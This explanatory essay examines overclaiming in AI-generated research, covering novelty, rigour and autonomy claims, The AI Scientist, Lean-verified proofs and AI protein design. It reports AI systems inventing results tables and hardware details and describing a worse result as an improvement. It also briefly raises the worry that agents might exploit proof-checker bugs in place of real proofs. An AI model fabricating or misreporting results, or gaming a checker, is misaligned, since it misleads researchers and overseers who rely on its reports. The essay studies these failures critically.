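# Overclaiming in AI-Generated Research: Testing Claims of Novelty, Rigour and Autonomy

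## How automated systems write papers and where their claims come from

An automated research system is software, built on language models, that carries out several stages of research, usually everything from the first idea to the finished paper. The best-known systems work on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and require no lab work or patients. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia released one of the first such systems, The AI Scientist, which could produce a paper for about $15. A second version followed in 2025, and an article on both appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

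Papers written by automated systems often describe their methods as novel and their experiments as comprehensive, and the systems' builders often call the whole process autonomous. Some of these claims may be true. Overclaiming means claiming more than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A novelty claim is a claim that a method or finding was not already known, a rigour claim is that the experiments were sound and support the stated conclusions, and an autonomy claim is that the system, not people, made the decisions that produced the result.

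A language model writes the generated paper, following instructions. The developers write a separate paper about the system, usually with a section on its limits, and their company or university then publishes a public announcement. All three texts can contain the word "novel", but the basis for that claim depends on who wrote it.

### From a code template to a finished paper

The core of the system is an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as code, search and files. A scaffold (some authors say "harness") is an ordinary program that gives the model its tools and instructions and fixes the order of work. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the scaffold of the first version, including its prompts, in enough detail for a reader to trace how the system produces a paper.

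Work starts from one of three code templates that people supply. The first trains a small diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into data, on simple two-dimensional shapes. The second trains a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third concerns "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on unseen problems jumps long after it has mastered its training examples. Each template reproduces a standard training run and includes plotting code and the section headings of a conference paper. The unmodified run is the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat.

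The prompt for ideas describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" hoping to publish a significant paper. It asks for an "impactful and creative idea" with a title, an experimental plan and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The model therefore first rates the novelty of its own idea before any search or experiment. The prompt also asks for caution in the ratings, but this had little effect. In a run on grokking for which Lu and colleagues list each idea, nearly every proposal has an 8 or a 9 for novelty.

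Many of those proposals keep the template's experiment and change one part of it, such as the optimiser, the activation function or how the network's starting weights are set. This is template filling, which means producing a paper by varying parts of a fixed experiment, codebase or paper structure that is either standard or supplied by people. Such a study can be useful, for example when it compares starting weights on a phenomenon that nobody fully understands, but 8 or 9 is a high novelty score for it.

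Next the model checks its idea against Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. In each of up to ten rounds, it writes a query and receives the top ten results with their abstracts. It may stop and decide at any point. The prompt tells the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty", but the rule for deciding is lenient. An idea counts as novel if, after "sufficient searching", the model has found no paper that significantly overlaps with it. The model itself judges what is sufficient and what overlaps. It can answer only "novel" or "not novel", so it has no way to report that the search went badly. The prompt also advises that a query works best if the model can "recall the exact name of the paper" it wants. The check will therefore be weakest for papers the model doesn't remember, which are the ones it is meant to find.

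The system labelled most of its ideas novel. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the model, it passed 49 of 51 ideas on the diffusion template, 50 of 52 on the language template and 47 of 51 on grokking. With GPT-4o it passed all 51 grokking ideas, while Llama 3.1 passed only 31 of 51 on diffusion. Lu and colleagues warn that these rates are hard to compare, since each model assessed its own ideas. The grokking ideas that Sonnet rejected included ones about "lottery tickets", "double descent" and "phase transition", established terms that a keyword search would probably find immediately. Two nearly identical proposals to track mutual information during training, 31 ideas apart in the same run, both passed as novel.

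For an idea that passes, a coding assistant named Aider plans up to five experiments, edits the template and runs it. If a run crashes or takes longer than two hours, Aider receives the error and tries to fix it up to four times. The execution logs record what code ran and what it returned. They are useful for checking the paper because they hold the results before a model has put them into prose. The model also keeps notes in the style of a lab journal, and the write-up draws on those notes and the plots.

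During the write-up, the system fills in a blank conference paper section by section, with tips on what each section should contain, and then searches for citations for up to 20 rounds. Readers of machine learning papers expect an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes, so an early version of the writing prompt told the model always to include ablations. When it had run none, it sometimes invented the entire table of results. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed, but it still invented smaller details. Such papers usually name their hardware, and one generated paper listed V100 graphics chips, although the experiments ran on H100s and the model had no way of knowing which chips were used.

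*AI-Researcher*, by Tang, Xia and colleagues, presents another system, from the University of Hong Kong, in which the format shapes the claims even more openly. The paper describes a proposal form in which every idea has a motivation that establishes the need for "paradigm-shifting approaches" and a method that introduces "novel theoretical frameworks or algorithmic innovations". The form requires a breakthrough whether or not the system has one to report. The paper's diagram of the writing stage also includes a sentence with blanks for the technique that inspired the work, the method and the task.

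The AI reviewer (some authors say "LLM judge") comes last. It is a language model that grades a paper or audits its integrity. The first AI Scientist used GPT-4o with the review guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GPT-4o wrote five reviews and merged them into one, with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. It worked from the text of the manuscript, and the published procedure does not include searching the literature or inspecting the code. It could therefore catch a paper that argued badly for its own novelty, but had little chance of detecting that a claim of novelty was false.

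### How "no match found" becomes "novel"

Suppose a model proposes slowing a network's training whenever two successive batches of data would move its weights in opposite directions, and calls this "disagreement-paced training". Suppose also that engineers published the same rule for radio equipment decades ago, under the name "sign-consistent step control".

The model searches for "disagreement-paced training", a name it has just made up, and finds nothing called that. It then tries "batch disagreement neural networks" and gets papers about human annotators who disagree over labels and about groups of models that vote. "Adaptive learning rate" returns ten well-known methods, and none of their abstracts mentions disagreement. The old paper shares no phrase with any of these queries. After a fourth round, the model labels the idea "novel", and the scaffold sets a field in the idea's file to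 "true".

The search established only that four queries, in vocabulary the model chose, returned no abstract the model judged too similar. None of these details are recorded in the field. The system then runs the experiments and writes the paper without checking novelty again. When the model drafts the related-work section, it contrasts its own method with the adaptive methods it found ("unlike existing schedules, which ignore disagreement between batches"). This is retrieval-based positioning, which means calling work new because a literature search found nothing similar, and defining the contribution by comparison with the papers the search did find. The model's abstract describes "a novel method for adaptive training". The AI reviewer reads the abstract and lists "novel approach to learning rates" among the strengths, so the word "novel" now appears in three documents on the evidence of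 the same four queries.

The generated paper that Lu and colleagues examine most closely, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", went through the same steps. It proposed splitting a diffusion model's network into a global branch and a local branch, balanced by learned weights. The language model rated the idea 8 for novelty, and after the search the file read "novel": true. The abstract proposes "a novel architecture". The AI reviewer listed "novel approach" as a strength and scored the paper 4 for originality and 3 each for quality, clarity and significance, but recommended rejection.

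The developers thought the direction was well motivated and, as far as they knew, not widely studied. When they read the code, however, they found that the layer meant to enlarge the local branch's input did not do so, because the program used only two of its four outputs. The rest looked to them like a mixture of experts, a familiar design in which several sub-networks divide the work. They stopped short of calling the paper a reworded old method. The learned weights changed during denoising, which suggested to them that something non-trivial was happening, but they doubted the paper's explanation of why its method worked.

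### The second version

The system in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) no longer uses a code template. It starts from a broad topic, drafts something like a grant proposal, and writes its code from scratch. The prompt for ideas includes a blunter instruction than before, "make sure they are novel", along with instructions to explain how the proposal differs from existing literature and to run at least one search before settling on it.

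Claims can get weaker as well as stronger as a paper moves through an automated pipeline. The form for an idea now includes an abstract, so the model drafts one before it runs any experiments. For a paper that later passed review at a workshop, this early abstract described "a novel training method" for helping networks recombine what they have learned, and predicted "significant improvements". The experiments found no significant improvement. The final abstract reports that plainly and refers only to "a training method". Nothing published shows why "novel" was removed. The writing prompt may have helped, since it included an instruction to represent the results accurately and an explanation that the workshop wanted negative findings.

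The second version runs a tree search instead of a single line of experiments. Each node of the tree is one attempt, with a plan, a script, its results and its plots. If the script crashes, or a vision model flags problems in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it in a child node. If the script works, a child node may try to improve on it. The search has four stages. The first gets a basic prototype running. The second tunes settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets. The third carries out the actual research plan, and the fourth runs ablations. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from that node.

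The system also repeats the best experiments from different random starting points and reports the average and the spread, which Yamada and colleagues say is done "to ensure scientific rigor and reproducibility". Repeats guard against a lucky start, but they can't reveal that the code implements the wrong idea, since every repeat runs the same code. Making many attempts and carrying forward the best one also makes selective reporting possible, which means reporting the favourable runs or papers and leaving out how many others were tried.

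The prompts also include a check for rigour after the draft is complete. The model has to consider a list of questions, including whether "the writing" is "clear, and scientifically rigorous". No new experiment follows from the answer, and the model can satisfy the question by editing sentences.

### What developers and publicists add

Some descriptions of the novelty check present a failure to find overlapping work as a guarantee that none exists. In the prompt, an idea is novel if the model has found no overlapping paper. In the 2024 paper, the search lets the system discard ideas "too similar to existing literature". But Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in the *Nature* article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, that the check serves "to enforce novelty". In its 2024 announcement, Sakana AI explains that the system may search Semantic Scholar "to make sure its idea is novel".

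Both the announcement and the abstract of the 2024 paper credit the system with "fully automatic scientific discovery", so publicists are not solely responsible for the claim. The two texts differ more in how firmly they qualify it. Both list flaws, including faulty implementations and unfair comparisons, but only the paper adds that its authors do not recommend taking the generated science "at face value", and that practitioners should treat the generated papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

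The 2026 publicity also states its strong claims prominently and discloses the limits in places fewer people read. Sakana AI writes that the first version "autonomously generated novel ideas" and that a paper from the second passed "rigorous" peer review. Further down the same page, it concedes that the system produces naive ideas and struggles with "deep methodological rigor". The *Nature* abstract gives the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, which Sakana AI's announcement omits. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) claims autonomy in the headline and mentions the underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations in the body.

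### What each claim would need

A novelty claim needs a search by someone who knows the field's older terms, and a direct comparison with the closest earlier method. If the claim is of a methodological insight, the new idea about method should also account for the result, so removing it should make the result worse. An ablation is the usual way to test this. Lu and colleagues suspected that the strong results in another of their generated papers, on imitating several writing styles at once, might be explained by the method having made the network bigger. Comparing it with a baseline of equal size would have helped to test this.

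A rigour claim requires code that does what the text describes, a baseline that was given a fair chance, and enough runs to rule out luck. Each reported number also needs provenance, a traceable link to the run that produced it. Even traceable numbers can still be described wrongly. Lu and colleagues found that the main results table of the dual-scale paper matched the execution logs exactly, but the text described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as a "3.3% improvement". A demanding test of such work is a shadow evaluation, in which an agent takes on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result, because they have already done the research and know where it goes wrong.

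Supporting a claim of autonomy requires a record of who chose the topic, the data and the idea, who decided which runs to continue, and who picked the paper that the public saw. Developers use "autonomous" loosely. Tang and colleagues describe AI-Researcher as both "fully autonomous" and needing "minimal human intervention" in the same abstract, and its users supply 10 to 15 reference papers to start it off. Yamada and colleagues call their workshop manuscripts fully autonomous because no one edited them, although people chose which ideas to pursue and which finished drafts to submit.

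The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) classifies systems more strictly, on a scale from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where a system completes research without needing people for routine work. It places both versions of The AI Scientist at L2, where AI carries out the work and humans verify it. A system's level does not depend on how many stages it covers, so a system can go from idea to finished PDF without a pause and remain at L2 if people still have to judge whether its output is valid, new and fit to accept.

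## The case that AI systems now make discoveries themselves

The best argument that AI systems now make discoveries rests on results that people can test without trusting the system or its developers, rather than on papers like the ones above. Examples include a proof that a computer can check step by step, or a protein that sticks to its target in someone else's laboratory. Supporters argue that if such a result passes, it is a discovery whatever produced it, and that if an AI system did the decisive thinking, crediting a person would also be an overclaim. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argues that people who claimed to have written a proof that came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into checkable code, and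 they take responsibility for the proofs being correct but not credit for the mathematical arguments.

### How the claims changed

Developers were writing about automated "discovery" before they had results this strong. In the abstract of their 2024 paper on The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues wrote that language models could now "perform research independently", and that this was "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery in machine learning". They reported papers good enough for a top conference, but based this only on scores from their own AI reviewer. Later in the paper, they described the typical output as "medium-quality".

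The 2026 *Nature* article, by the same group with two new members, makes more careful claims about quality. Its title refers to the automation of "AI research", whereas the 2024 title referred to "Scientific Discovery". Researchers on Lu and colleagues' own team read the three papers the group had sent to a workshop, and thought one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. But the group still describes the process as automated "end to end", although people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They argue that the same papers would have appeared without this selection, but among many others and at a higher total cost. The group also broadened its claim of a new era. In 2024 the era was for machine learning, but the *Nature* article closes by describing one in which discovery in general "is no longer a solely human pursuit".

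Between those two papers, startups made stronger claims. In 2025, Intology got a paper by its agent Zochi into the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language and computing. The company wrote in *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* that Zochi had "independently produced a scientific discovery" and called it "the first PhD-level agent". Further down, the announcement states that people supplied the research area, made the figures, verified the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers. That November, Intology (2025) introduced another system, Locus, as the first "to outperform human experts at AI R&D", claiming "superhuman results" on a set of research tasks that usually take experts several days.

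The claims for Carl, an agent built by the Autoscience Institute, became more qualified as reporters looked at them. When Carl launched in March 2025, AI News (2025) reported that it had produced its papers with "minimal human involvement". In April, Buntz (2025) reported the company's statement that people had edited only the citations and formatting of Carl's latest paper. The founder, Eliot Cowan, called the earlier work "end-to-end AI-generated research" but said the company was still trying to achieve full autonomy. In January 2026, Undark (2026) described Carl's papers as the product of "varying levels of human input".

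Tang and colleagues made perhaps the boldest claim about the kind of work AI systems do, concluding in a 2025 preprint that AI-Researcher enables "genuine scientific innovation rather than mere task execution". In the next sentence they call the system a "substantial step toward truly autonomous AI scientists", a weaker claim than the "fully autonomous" of their published abstract. Their evidence was a comparison with 22 benchmark papers, using language models as judges.

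The claims about mathematics in 2026 are just as strong, but the evidence is much better. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI called this the first prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics to be "solved autonomously by AI". Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans for 80 years* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying there was "no doubt" that the solution was a milestone in AI mathematics.

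### Proofs that a computer can check

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, made a more modest claim for a bigger result. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* that no paper set out the argument. Alpöge released the proof only as source code for Lean, a proof assistant.

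A proof in Lean is a program in which every step has to follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A small component called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. It checks only the proof, so neither exaggeration in the accompanying note nor the author's reputation can affect the result. The first AI Scientist could put an invented table of ablations into a finished PDF, but an invented lemma won't compile in Lean unless the author adds it as an axiom. Checkers can find such additions by listing the axioms that the proof uses.

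Nobody could read all 17 million lines of Alpöge's code, but the proof could be checked without doing so. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the next day, certified the proof as correct. The communities first checked the statement being proved, because a flawless proof can prove the wrong thing. If someone defined "non-trivial zero" so that no number qualified, for example, the hypothesis would be true but worthless. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

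In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged his own checks as they finished. He found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hard part. He also found that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definitions. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the verdicts came from the checkers rather than from Claude's opinion of the proof, and other people got the same ones.

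Checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. He has not yet seen an agent try this unasked. His remedy was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's library. A flawed proof could get past all of them only if each had a bug that let it through.

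The proof is correct, but its Lean code doesn't show who found it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account. He began with an easier version of the problem and steered the search towards a setting where combining two ideas looked possible, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is good evidence that Claude contributed something important, but also evidence that Alpöge, a specialist drawn to the problem since he was a student, directed the search.

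Lean can't settle disputes about prior work either. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians had found the proof, and that Lean had confirmed it. But according to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, another mathematician complained that "very similar ideas in the literature" had gone uncredited. She said she would call the omission professional malpractice if a human who knew of the earlier results had made it.

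Lean would also accept a proof of something trivial, so people still have to judge importance. That is easy here because the Clay Mathematics Institute put both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem on its list of million-dollar prize problems in 2000. A solution to a famous open problem is also likely to be new, since specialists would probably know if someone had already solved it, though the ideas inside the proof may still be old.

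A proof can also be checked and still be hard to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a proof in his own field, complexity theory. He found that the write-up spent a long time on routine setup and then introduced the key step "without any fuss or fanfare". He wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". This is almost the reverse of overclaiming, because the proof contained a new idea and the text barely drew attention to it.

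### Proteins that outside laboratories tested

Laboratory experiments can test hypotheses in biology, a role similar to Lean's in checking mathematical proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes systems from Google and FutureHouse whose hypotheses human collaborators tested in the laboratory. A larger test, with published counts of successes and failures, came in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target, and designing a new binder has usually taken specialists weeks or months per target.

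Anthropic gave the job to two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. It gave them a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), internet access, papers on protein design, and computing time to run the field's existing specialist design software. The models chose where on each target to aim, generated and refined candidates, and submitted 30 designs per target in each run. Both models worked on many targets at once for 48 hours, with up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Mythos Preview also worked on targets one at a time, with 24 hours and up to 2,500 H100 hours for each. Anthropic's staff approved access requests, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific guidance once the campaign started.

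Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Anthropic had picked 16 targets but left one out because the target protein clumped together and the measurements were inconclusive. When the models worked on all their targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs bound. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as the typical rate, based on a public database. For at least four targets, the best design bound at least as tightly as the best previously reported binder. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface, had confirmed binding.

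These counts are hard to inflate. Adaptyv tested the designs without knowing which model had made each protein, and measured each one in duplicate at five concentrations of the target. The total includes the 966 failures, so readers can see how many attempts the successes took.

The comparison with human experts is weaker, because no human team had the same targets, software, time and computing budget. Adaptyv instead used its past design competitions for comparison. On one target, RBX1, Mythos Preview had a 40% hit rate when working on that target alone, against 3.7% for the competition's entrants, and its top-ranked design beat the winner of a field of 245. But entrants may not have had thousands of hours of H100 time, and Claude failed to beat the best entry in the Nipah virus competition.

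Anthropic also took some care over novelty by including two targets from Adaptyv's most recent competitions, so that Claude couldn't simply draw on successes in its training data or online. It told Claude to make sure that its designs for every target were original, but that check depends on the model, as the novelty check in The AI Scientist did. The campaign supports the claim that Claude found new proteins that bind. It is much weaker evidence of a methodological insight, since Claude combined existing design tools, and Adaptyv itself praised how well Claude "orchestrated" those tools.

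The campaign also did not test whether any of the proteins would make a drug. Adaptyv describes binding as "only the first step". Later steps would include testing whether a protein is stable enough to manufacture, whether its binding has the intended effect in living cells, and whether the protein is safe in animals and people. Anthropic plans more laboratory work to confirm the hit rates and binding strength.

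### From tested results to a general claim

Supporters conclude from cases like these that intellectual contributions, in Intology's words, "should be judged by their substance rather than their source". That seems right for a proof or a binding measurement. It would be odd to accept a theorem and then reject it on learning that a language model, not a person, had found the proof.

The principle is also a reply to critics who hold AI papers to a standard that people don't meet, since human researchers overstate their results too. Maier notes that claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and that almost all are wrong. A fair test would compare generated papers with ordinary human ones. Human overclaiming doesn't make generated papers more reliable, but overclaiming alone can't show that AI systems can't make discoveries.

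Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a senior author of both AI Scientist papers, bases his argument on where the technology is heading. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, he describes his system's papers as "okay but not great", with some truly creative ideas but poor execution. He expects peer review to have to cope with "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term. He thinks AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people, and that humans will mostly curate what the systems find.

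The *Nature* article's evidence for this trend is mixed. Papers produced by newer language models score higher, but the group's own AI reviewer assigned the scores, and it accepted about half of the papers that human reviewers had rejected. Lu and colleagues also cite a measurement showing that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. They concede that some weaknesses, such as confident errors, have been surprisingly hard to fix, and that it is unclear whether AI can produce ideas resembling science's great conceptual leaps.

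That last doubt has become less credible in mathematics, where recent results support Clune better than his own system does. Ars Technica reported that when the unit distance result came out in May 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself". By the end of November, AI had helped resolve two of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

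We can't infer from progress that fast how much people will still contribute. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that The AI Scientist's approach was "without any real novelty". She expects a future of "advanced human-agent interaction", where people scrutinise the work and add to it. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge guided the search and Claude supplied a crucial step, which fits her prediction at least as well as Clune's.

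### Results without an independent test

The successes come mostly from areas where results can be checked quickly. Anthropic likewise says that most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where "verification is relatively fast". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a similar pattern in scientific software, where one system found improvements wherever a program could score the result. Perhaps AI systems do better when they can try repeatedly against a reliable test, or perhaps they also do good work elsewhere that is hard to identify. In either case, it would be a mistake to assume the same success rate in fields without such a test.

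A typical AI-generated machine learning paper is much harder to verify than a Lean proof. The same system often chooses the baseline, runs the experiments and describes the results. Someone else can rerun the code to check the numbers, but that wouldn't test the explanation of why the method works or the claim that it is new.

In a chemistry experiment from the same Anthropic announcement, Claude Opus 5 analysed a spectrum, a series of peaks produced by the hydrogen atoms in a compound. Adding heavy water to the sample should make certain peaks shrink or vanish, and Claude first reported that all four peaks it had flagged were gone. It then checked its work, found that only two had disappeared, and corrected the report. The contract laboratory had run the same test independently, and its operator had reached the same conclusion, so there was good reason to trust the correction. When a paper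 addresses a question nobody else has studied, readers have no second answer to compare it with, and they can't infer from a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether the system caught its mistakes this time.

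## The case that the claims go beyond the evidence

Critics object to these claims in two ways. Some say the claims are false or unproven, for example because a "novel" method turns out to be an old one or the system has invented part of a results table. Others accept that a result is good but object to calling it a discovery by AI, because they think the phrase misdescribes how science works. A critic can hold either view without the other. A biologist who thinks all discovery is collective, for instance, may still be delighted with Claude's protein binders.

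### An outside test of the first AI Scientist

Finding out whether the labels are true requires running a system and checking its output. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) did this with the first version of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They noted that its most enthusiastic commentators had relied on information from Sakana AI and had not tried the system.

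The team asked the AI Scientist for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. The AI Scientist also needs a code template to start from, so the team wrote one that trained a simple algorithm to predict film ratings from one small public dataset. A third-year computer science student did the setup and ran the experiments, with GPT-4o as the language model.

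The system also needs example ideas, and the team knowingly gave it two that were not really novel. One was to adapt the learning rate during training, which is standard practice. The other was "e-fold cross-validation", which Beel's own group had recently proposed. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts and trains a model k times, testing it on a different part each time. The e-fold version saves energy by determining as it runs how many rounds are enough.

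The system came up with ten more ideas and labelled all twelve "novel". Beel and colleagues identify four of them as known techniques: the two examples, plus hybrid matrix factorization and micro-batching (processing training data in small pieces). They grant that some of the others may be new to recommender systems, though many only apply an existing technique there. The label was useless in this run because it didn't distinguish known ideas from possibly new ones. In earlier trials, the system had occasionally rejected an idea.

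The e-fold mistake is the most damaging because the earlier papers used the same name for the method and were available on Semantic Scholar, where the system searches. The system still labelled the idea novel, and its paper on e-fold cross-validation didn't cite any of them.

Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors. Micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorization were among the failures, so no paper claimed they were new. In the experiments that ran, the system changed little of the template code. Its first round of edits added an average of 529 characters to a template of 6,260, and later rounds added between 21 and 118. Beel and colleagues conclude that the system reworks the code it receives and does not devise new methods. Character counts are weak evidence for that, since a good idea may need only one line of code, but their other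 findings also support the conclusion.

Code that ran without errors could still test the wrong thing. The e-fold experiment was supposed to compare two, three, four and five rounds, but the program used two every time. It also never reran k-fold, the ordinary method that e-fold approximates, for comparison. The results made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold can save energy but can't improve on k-fold's performance.

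The system wrote papers on all seven completed experiments. The papers were six to eight pages long, with a median of five references. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a section containing only the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers. One claimed to have made an algorithm more energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up and the paper did not address whether the one-second difference was meaningful.

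The system's own AI reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but this is weak evidence that it could recognise a bad paper, because it rejected nearly everything. When the team gave it ten papers written by people, it rejected nine. Human reviewers had accepted five of the ten, and the only one the AI reviewer accepted was one they had rejected. Its common complaint about the seven papers was that the research used a single small dataset, which the team had supplied. It did not notice the missing sections or the flawed results.

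The main experiments cost $42, or $6 per paper. They also took about 25 hours of human work, mostly the student's, or about three and a half hours per paper. Writing the template took 15 of those hours. Installing the system took another five, which are not included in the total. Beel and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to write a paper of similar quality, and an undergraduate 20 to 40.

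The evaluators compare the system's output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they also call the system "a significant leap forward" and expect later systems to overcome its flaws. They concede that they tested one topic with one dataset and one template. Twelve ideas are also too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

### What later versions changed

This was a test of an early system, and the second AI Scientist changed several of the parts that failed. It writes its own code, so users no longer need to spend 15 hours on a template. It tries to repair crashed scripts in new branches of its search, uses a vision model to check the plots, and has to get training working on at least two datasets before the main experiments. It must also search the literature at least once while forming an idea.

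Those changes protect less against a mistake like the one in the e-fold experiment, where the script runs without errors but tests the wrong thing. A language model still decides whether its own search was good enough to call an idea new. *AutoResearch AI* credits the second version with a better search structure and workshop-level results, but considers the case for its scientific impact much weaker than the case that it can complete tasks.

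The models have changed even more than the scaffold. Beel and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and by late 2026 language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The failure rate of five in twelve therefore can't be assumed to hold for the systems of 2026.

### Noticing a pattern and explaining it

Improvements in models don't resolve critics' objections to the word "discovery". On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses and human scientists test them. The company said the laboratory had made its first discovery. In 21 hours, 950 agents had found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

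MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) explains why Anthropic's announcement annoyed some biologists. Finding a strange stretch of DNA that encodes an interesting enzyme is one step towards a breakthrough. Someone then has to work out what the enzyme does, and then how to make it useful. Anthropic had announced only a pattern. The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the article. Priority is also disputed. In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a Copenhagen researcher said the finding matched his team's own work.

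Harrington's argument is strong against the comparison with CRISPR, which treats a pattern nobody has yet explained as if it were as important as a mechanism people understand. It is weaker as a reason to dismiss the work. The agents narrowed some 200,000 candidates down to a few worth exploring, and *Media Monitor* reports that the magazine itself considers this legitimate scientific work and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. The claim "Claude found a promising candidate" would have been fair and still impressive.

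The gap between noticing and explaining is narrower in mathematics, because a proof establishes that a statement must be true, but a proof may still not help anyone see why. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) proposes a demanding test for understanding, which requires a new idea that, once put into words, makes a person say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. Yuen's experience with the quantum proof suggests that a correct and important result can fail this test, since the Lean code gave him no understanding.

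### Whether a discovery can belong to an AI system

A broader objection is that new knowledge comes from many people and a growing stock of tools. MIT Technology Review reports that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than instruments like the microscope, and that some people find this incompatible with how science works. Anthropic's agents searched DNA sequences that scientists had collected over years, and human scientists were there to run the experiments. The protein campaign also depended on existing specialist design software. Maria Liakata likewise predicts that people will scrutinise and add to what agents produce. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against the results. She writes that laboratories have already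 confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

If this were a reason not to credit AI, it would also be a reason not to credit human discoverers, who depend on other people's data, instruments and ideas but still get credit for what they added. The microscope comparison is also poor, because Anthropic's agents picked the pattern out of a huge number of candidates, and a microscope doesn't choose which slide to look at. If science is collective, that is a reason to doubt any claim to sole credit, whether a person makes it or a company makes it on behalf of its model.

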